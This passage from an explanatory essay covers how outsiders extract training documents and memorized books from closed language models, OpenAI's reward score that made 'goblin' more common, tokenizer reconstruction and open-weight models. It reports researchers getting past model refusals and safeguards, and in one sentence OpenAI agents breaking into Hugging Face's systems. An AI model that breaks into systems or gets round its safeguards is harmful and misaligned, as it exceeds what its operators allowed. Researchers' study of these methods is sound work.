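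In comments on his post, Weiss explained how he looked for the beginning and end of the document. After the last line, he compared 20 continuations of five tokens each and none of them agreed, which suggested that the text ended there. Claude also identified that section as the last one when he asked it directly. The beginning was less stable, as continuations of the first sentence varied a lot after the word "develop", though this usually didn't affect the rest of the paragraph.

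### What agreement between samples shows

If the most likely continuation has probability $q$, the chance that 20 independent samples all produce it is $q^{20}$. With $q$ at 0.5, that is about one in a million. For all 20 to agree even 5% of the time, $q$ has to be at least 0.86. A model writing new prose rarely gives any one five-token sequence that much probability, because it could word the sentence in many ways, but a model that has memorized a passage gives nearly all the probability to the exact wording.

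Agreement is weaker evidence at a low temperature, which widens the lead of the likeliest token. Suppose a model is split 60 to 40 between two next tokens:

| Temperature | Probability of the likelier token | Chance that 20 samples all pick it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 in 27,000 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 71% |
| 0 | 100% | 100%, apart from rounding errors |

Even at a low temperature, agreement over a long text is still evidence that the text was not newly written. At 0.1, ten choices as close as this one would all be unanimous only about 3% of the time, and 14,000 tokens of newly written prose would contain many close choices. Even at 0, the rounding errors that Rumbelow and Watkins suspected would occasionally make two answers diverge.

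Weiss compared the extraction with another user's, which had started from a different context, and some sections matched word for word. This is better evidence, because temperature can't make different prompts produce the same text.

A model can also give a stable answer that it never memorized. For example, text-davinci-002 reliably read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "disperse", although nothing in its training gave the token that meaning. A model seems less likely to invent 14,000 tokens so consistently, but Weiss acknowledged that he could not rule out a "consistent hallucination". Agreement also doesn't show that the wording is right, because the most common continuation may differ from the original where the model remembers a sentence poorly.

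Weiss also couldn't tell at which stage of training the model had learned the text. Someone had claimed that Claude's base model had never been trained on it. Weiss thought this was likely but couldn't check, because the API gave him access only to the finished Claude.

### Confirmation by the developer

About a week after the release, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, in which a model learns from example text. She said the extractions weren't always completely accurate but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

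On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published the document as Claude's constitution. It has more than 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times as many as Weiss recovered (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). The difference may come from later additions rather than gaps in his extraction, since Askell had said that Anthropic was still revising the document. Outsiders can't measure how accurate the extraction was without the version that Opus 4.5 was trained on.

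Newer Claude models, including Fable 5 and Haiku 5.5, reject the prefill that Weiss relied on. Outsiders can still send one request 20 times and compare the answers, but they have to ask for the document in an ordinary message, so the model may refuse, summarize or comment. Several newer models also fix the temperature. This matters less because the API's default is 1, and agreement between answers is the strongest evidence at that temperature.

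Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list no retirement of Opus 4.5 up to 9 November 2026, so people could still repeat the original extraction. The notes also describe a "reasoning_extraction" refusal on Fable 5, for requests that Anthropic blocks under its rules against reverse engineering a model or duplicating its outputs. Customers have had to pay for these refusals since September. The name suggests that Anthropic is mainly protecting the model's reasoning, and it is unclear whether a request for a training document would trigger this refusal.

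### Books without log-probabilities

Cooper and colleagues had measured how much of various books open-weight models had memorized, using the probability the models gave each passage. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to show memorization in closed models using only text. They gave each of four models the opening words of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the team had to work around their safeguards.

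The team counted text as extracted only if at least 100 words matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest matching passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
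| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each row comes from one run, and the settings differed between models, so the table does not rank the models by how much they have memorized.

These companies don't disclose whether the book was in their training text, so the argument depends on the length of the matches. A model that had not memorized the book would almost never produce 100 consecutive words of it. The team also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cut-offs, and none could continue it.

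Some of the output only resembled a book. GPT-4.1 wrote a scene like one in *A Game of Thrones*, in which a gaunt, pale figure emerges from the trees to face a young knight, but no passage was close enough to the original to count as a match. A chat user who remembered the plot might have mistaken this for the real text, so outsiders need a copy of the book to compare against.

Low scores are harder to interpret without logprobs. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% score is a minimum. Most of the team's experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and in any one of them the model may have memorized little or the method may have failed to extract what it had memorized. The open-weight study could tell these cases apart because it measured passages that the model would almost never produce.

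The team set the temperature to 0, which matters more here than it did for Weiss. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it reproduces a 100-token passage every time at temperature 0 but only 37% of the time at temperature 1. Testing a newer Claude model this way would take more attempts. The most successful extraction used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in February 2026, so outsiders can't simply rerun it, though researchers can apply to Anthropic for continued access.

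### Goblins

On 28 April, Willison (2026) quoted an instruction that OpenAI gave to GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The instruction made an exception for creatures that were clearly relevant to the question. Outsiders could read the instruction, but they didn't know why OpenAI had written it. Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026) could give the reason the next day only because OpenAI had published it.

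According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users had complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits and included the word "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across it a few times. The word had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch. Users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

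OpenAI found that answers to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy answer had about 78 times as many as other answers. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". During training, these words also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5.

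Outsiders could have done part of this work. Suppose that "goblin" appeared in one answer in 1,000 before GPT-5.1. Detecting a 175% rise would have taken about 10,000 answers from each model. Someone who thought to compare personalities would have needed only about 100 answers from each, because at the same base rate the word would have appeared in about eight of Nerdy's answers and probably in none from the other personalities. They would have learned that the word was concentrated in Nerdy, but not that a training score had rewarded it.

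OpenAI's explanation fits its evidence, but the strongest test would be to train the same model without that score and count the goblins in its output. OpenAI removed the score from later training, but GPT-5.5's training had already started. Outsiders can't check the explanation because they don't have the scores or the training data.

### Which steps survive

The three cases follow a similar pattern:

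| Finding | Who noticed it | Who confirmed it, and how | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training document in Claude Opus 4.5 | Weiss, from the model's answers | Weiss, with prefills, and then Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Memorized books | Ahmed and colleagues, who mostly chose books that an open-weight model had memorized | Ahmed and colleagues, at up to $135 per run in the costs they list | Ahmed and colleagues in part |
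| Goblins | Users and OpenAI's staff | OpenAI, from ChatGPT's traffic | OpenAI, from its training scores and data |

People noticed all three from ordinary output, and no change to an API can prevent that as long as people use the models. But they can only notice an anomaly this way if it shows up in the text. Weiss pointed out that he would need to know how another internal document begins before he could find it.

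Outsiders can still confirm a finding, but doing so now takes more work or gives a less certain result. The prefill in Weiss's method kept the model on the document, so a replacement would need more samples and more judgement about which answers to count. For the goblins, most of the work is collecting enough answers, which logprobs would make largely unnecessary.

Explaining a finding usually requires knowing how the model was trained. Ahmed and colleagues could infer that the models had trained on text from the books, but not whether that text came from a pirated collection, long quotations on websites or a licensed copy. Only the developers know the source, and they decide how much to explain.

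### A counterexample: Claude's tokenizer

Anthropic has not published a tokenizer for Claude 3 or any later model, but outsiders have worked out a good deal about how these tokenizers behave.

In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, Rando and Tramèr asked Claude 3 to repeat a string and saw the answer arrive over the network in small pieces. To test whether each piece was one token, they had the model repeat "asdfasdfasdf" and cut the answer off after one token, then after two. The results, "as" and "asdf", were consistent with this. Their token counts also matched the API's, except that the API always reported three more, perhaps for hidden markers.

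They were unsure how faithful the result was. The method works only for text that the model can repeat, so it would fail on the glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins were looking for. A model can also split a word into different tokens when writing it than the tokenizer would when reading it.

*ctok*, a program on Sander Land's GitHub account, avoids this problem by using Anthropic's token-counting service, which returns a token count without the model having to repeat anything. The service returns 10 tokens for "hello, world" on both Claude 3 and Opus 4.8, but a fixed overhead for each message takes up seven of those tokens on Claude 3 and six on Opus 4.8. The text itself is therefore three tokens on Claude 3 and four on Opus 4.8. "hello" is a single token on Claude 3 but two on Opus 4.8, which *ctok* shows as "h" and "ello".

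The project has identified 48,813 pieces of the tokenizer used from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6, and 15,283 pieces of the one introduced with Opus 4.7, by measuring millions of texts. For each piece except a few special markers, it publishes a test string showing that the piece counts as one token. The reconstruction gave the exact token count for all 250 programming documents and all 22 programming-language samples that the project had kept out of its search.

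Customers could see on their bills that Opus 4.7 used more tokens than Opus 4.6. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, found that one text took 5,039 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 7,335 on Opus 4.7, or 1.46 times as many, which is above Anthropic's stated maximum. A likely explanation is that the newer tokenizer has fewer long pieces, so it has to split more words, as it does with "hello". Outsiders confirmed the increase with a few requests and found this likely mechanism, but not Anthropic's reason for the change.

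Token counts are an exception to this pattern because a tokenizer is a fixed program that gives the same count for the same text every time. One request can test a guess about it, while testing a guess about a model's habits would take thousands of samples. Unlike the goblins, its counts don't depend on which answers a company rewarded during training. Anthropic also charges by the token, so it has a commercial reason to keep reporting counts.

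When two ways of splitting a word give the same number of tokens, *ctok* picks one by a fixed rule. Because the reconstruction relies on counts alone, that split may not match the one Anthropic's tokenizer uses. *ctok* also can't list tokens that nobody has tested, so a string like " SolidGoldMagikarp" would be in the reconstructed vocabulary only if someone had already sent it to the counting service.

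## How far do open-weight models make up for narrower APIs?

Outsiders can use token counts to rebuild much of Claude's tokenizer, but not to learn anything about its weights. Anyone who wants to record a model's activations or sort the rows of its embedding matrix needs an open-weight model. How well open-weight models make up for narrower APIs depends on how closely they resemble closed models and whether outsiders can run them.

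### From GPT-J to Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Rumbelow and Watkins published their glitch tokens in early 2023, the open-weight models they used were far smaller than GPT-3, the closed model that gave the strangest answers. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that more than a year passed before Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-R1, also open-weight, was quicker, coming out four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

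By late 2026 outsiders could download models much larger than GPT-3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 104 billion of them at a time. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters.

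*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached its score. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

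Other general measures give similar figures. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months. Its *Open-weight models*, a list of findings, gives about three months for October 2025, so the lag had not changed much.

The lag between open-weight and closed models is longer for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it regards the second result as weaker evidence. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that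 GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

It is hard to say whether open-weight models are catching up or falling further behind, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for models from 2025, which suggested that open-weight models were catching up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a newer Epoch AI figure for GLM-5.3 that is no smaller.

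These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Amazon's comparison has the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, higher than any closed model in the comparison. On Amazon's unpublished software tasks, it scored 58.6, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon had an interest in making Ergo look good on these tasks, but Ergo scored only 65.4.

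The opposite error is also possible. People who run private tests often use independent hosts, which may serve a degraded version of the model. Gao and colleagues found this at 11 of 31 endpoints.

The gap could also widen. In November 2026 the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall nine months behind. One reason is that the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Another is that closed developers are working to stop *distillation*, training a model on another model's output, partly by hiding their models' reasoning. If this is right, hiding that reasoning keeps outsiders from reading it and also delays the open-weight models they would study instead.

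### Similar scores, different faults

Open-weight models a few months behind the frontier are often good enough for finding anomalies. Vogel used a Llama model to explain the seahorse emoji anomaly, and Sun and colleagues found massive activations in models that were no longer the most advanced. Faults like these come from how language models work in general, so older models often have them too.

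Open-weight models are less useful for studying a fault that comes from one company's training. OpenAI released gpt-oss three months before GPT-5.1, the model in which "goblin" became more common, so no study of gpt-oss could have identified the training score that caused the increase. No open-weight model would have let Weiss recover Anthropic's document either. Kimi K3.1 Pro may match Claude Fable 5.1 on an index, but that is no reason to expect it to share Claude's peculiarities. The vocabulary and weights of gpt-oss did help outsiders study GPT-5, but only because OpenAI made both models.

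### Fitting a trillion parameters into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in memory:

$$\text{bytes of memory} = \frac{\text{number of parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

A trillion parameters therefore take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each, or 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. The table compares this with the smaller gpt-oss model. The published file sizes come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*.

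| Model | Parameters | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Published file, about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 21 GB | 10 GB | 13.7 GB |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 550 GB | 626 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | |

The real files are larger than the formula suggests because developers don't round every weight. In gpt-oss-20b, the 19.12 billion parameters in the expert blocks take 4.25 bits each, or 10.2 GB. If the other 1.8 billion take 16 bits each, they add 3.6 GB, for a total of 13.8 GB, which is almost exactly the size of the file.

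OpenAI designed gpt-oss-20b to run on a computer with 16 GB of memory, which many people have at home. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would fill the memory of more than thirty such computers. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, the smallest version of Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors.

An outsider could keep the weights on a disk and load only the blocks that each token needs. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 104 billion active parameters take up 52 GB at 4 bits. A drive that reads 5 GB per second would need about ten seconds to load them for each token, so a 500-token answer would take nearly an hour and a half. CrowdStrike sent 30,250 requests to each model in its study of political triggers, and repeating that study on Kimi at this speed would take about five years.

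Rounding the weights further would save memory but could change the behaviour under study. Perplexity's uncensored version of R1 refused political topics again once its weights had been rounded to 8 bits. An outsider who rounds a model's weights to fit it on a home computer may therefore find faults that the original doesn't have. This is less of a problem with gpt-oss. OpenAI rounded its weights before the last stages of training, so the 4-bit file is the model that OpenAI finished and tested.

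Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of at most a year earlier. So someone working at home is perhaps a year behind the frontier, compared with three or four months for someone with a data centre.

Tests on embedding matrices need the least hardware. In a model with 200,000 tokens and 8,000 numbers per row, E_in takes 3.2 GB at 16 bits per number, which a laptop can handle even if the model has trillions of parameters. Testing the 4,000 most suspicious tokens with three short prompts each would cost about a dollar through Amazon's service, at Ergo's price of $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens.

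Activations from a large model are expensive to get because most hosts return only text, so outsiders usually have to run the model themselves. Outsiders who can't do that can still notice and confirm a glitch token, but they have little chance of seeing what it does inside the model.

### What a download leaves out

A model's weights don't include the instructions or filters that a company puts around it. OpenAI warns that people who deploy gpt-oss may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's API. Outsiders who run the weights on their own computers therefore won't see faults in the company's filters.

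The released model may also differ from the one the developer could have built. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released version solves 81% of the problems in one hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version that Moonshot kept.

Most developers also keep the training text private. If outsiders had GPT-5's training text, they could search it for a spam phrase and see whether the phrase came from pornographic websites or only from blocklists. OLMo, by contrast, comes with its training data and with *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

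Checkpoints let an outsider find out when in training an anomaly arose. Suppose a developer has published 150 evenly spaced checkpoints. If the anomaly persists once it appears, the outsider can test the middle checkpoint, discard half of the range, and repeat, finding the first checkpoint with the anomaly in at most eight tests. If the developer has also published the order of the training data, the outsider only has to search 1/150 of it.

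They could then test the cause directly by resuming training from the last normal checkpoint without the suspect pages. Ines, the hobbyist in the invented case of the plumber's phone number, couldn't afford to retrain Larch from the start, but this would take far less computing. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. One 150th of that is 14,000 hours, still too much for a hobbyist but within reach of some universities.

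These releases are best for studying how anomalies arise in general. Researchers can use them to measure how rare a token must be before a model fails to repeat it, and a similar threshold may hold for closed models. But the releases don't reveal which strings were rare in GPT-5's training text.

### Using someone else's computer

NDIF, the shared service for experiments on large open-weight models, addresses the hardware problem. A model with 60 layers and 7,000 numbers per vector produces 420,000 activations per token, or about 840 MB for a text of 1,000 tokens at 16 bits. Sending all of that over the internet would be slow, so researchers submit their experiment as code, NDIF runs it where the model is hosted, and they get back only the results they asked for. They can change activations as well as read them, so they could repeat Vogel's "cat" injection on a model too large for their own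 machines. They can use only the models that NDIF hosts.

Access to activations may not be enough. Jane Street's contest API returned activations to any entrant, but saladino93 found the Game of Life trigger only by subtracting one set of weights from another. The subtraction works on stored files, so it needs disk space and time but not a data centre.

Outsiders depend on the developer's permission to use closed models. Anthropic lets researchers apply to keep using retired models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This helps researchers repeat old experiments, but they see no more of the model than customers once did.

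OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission for their attack and confirmed the results. The confirmation was valuable because outsiders can seldom check their findings about a closed model. But most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and an unknown hobbyist could not count on the same treatment.

A *legal safe harbour* would cover more people. It is a company's promise not to sue or ban anyone who tests its products in good faith and follows certain rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Software companies often make such promises to people who look for security holes. For language models, it would protect work that a company's terms might otherwise forbid, such as bypassing a model's safeguards to measure what it has memorized.

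A safe harbour would remove the risk of losing an account, which matters most to independent researchers without a university's lawyers. It wouldn't add embeddings or log-probabilities to an API that returns only text. The company would still decide what counts as good faith, unless a law defined it.

### The dispute over releasing weights

Releasing the weights is the simplest way to give outsiders more access, but people disagree about whether developers should do it. Supporters argue that more people can then look for faults and fix them. With DeepSeek-R1, for example, outsiders found hidden refusals, distinguished them from the filters in DeepSeek's app, and published retrained versions of the model. AISI adds that a developer can't change or withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Outsiders can therefore still repeat old experiments on GPT-J, but not on GPT-3.

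However, the number of people examining an open-weight model can be small. Only about 100 people entered Jane Street's contest, and few people who might investigate a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro have the hardware to inspect its internals.

The same permanence is the basis of the case against release. A company can repair a closed model or ban a user who abuses it. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add protections or revoke access after releasing weights. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its hacking tests on recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but a few repeated attempts got around the refusals.

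There is now evidence that a downloadable model can do serious damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. This worked for six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each time. The finding doesn't show that withholding the model would have prevented such damage, since closed models are stronger and some attackers can get access to them.

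Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face's experience supports Delangue's argument less than it seems to, because it is an AI company with unusually skilled staff.

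Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure how much risk the release would add. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result was still below its threshold for high risk. It also found that existing open-weight models came close to the retrained model's performance on most of the biological tests. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but each release raises the baseline for the next and makes the comparison easier to pass. A series of releases could therefore add a lot of risk without any one of them appearing to.

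Much of the research on anomalies doesn't need the strongest models, and some of it doesn't need a whole model. The GPT-3 token embeddings that Watkins asked OpenAI for would help an attacker little, because nobody can run a model from its embeddings alone. Even the full weights of GPT-3 would add little danger now that anyone can download far more capable models.

Developers that expect copyright lawsuits have another reason to keep even a harmless old model private. With its weights, outsiders can measure how much of a novel it has memorized, as Cooper and colleagues did for Llama while authors were suing Meta.
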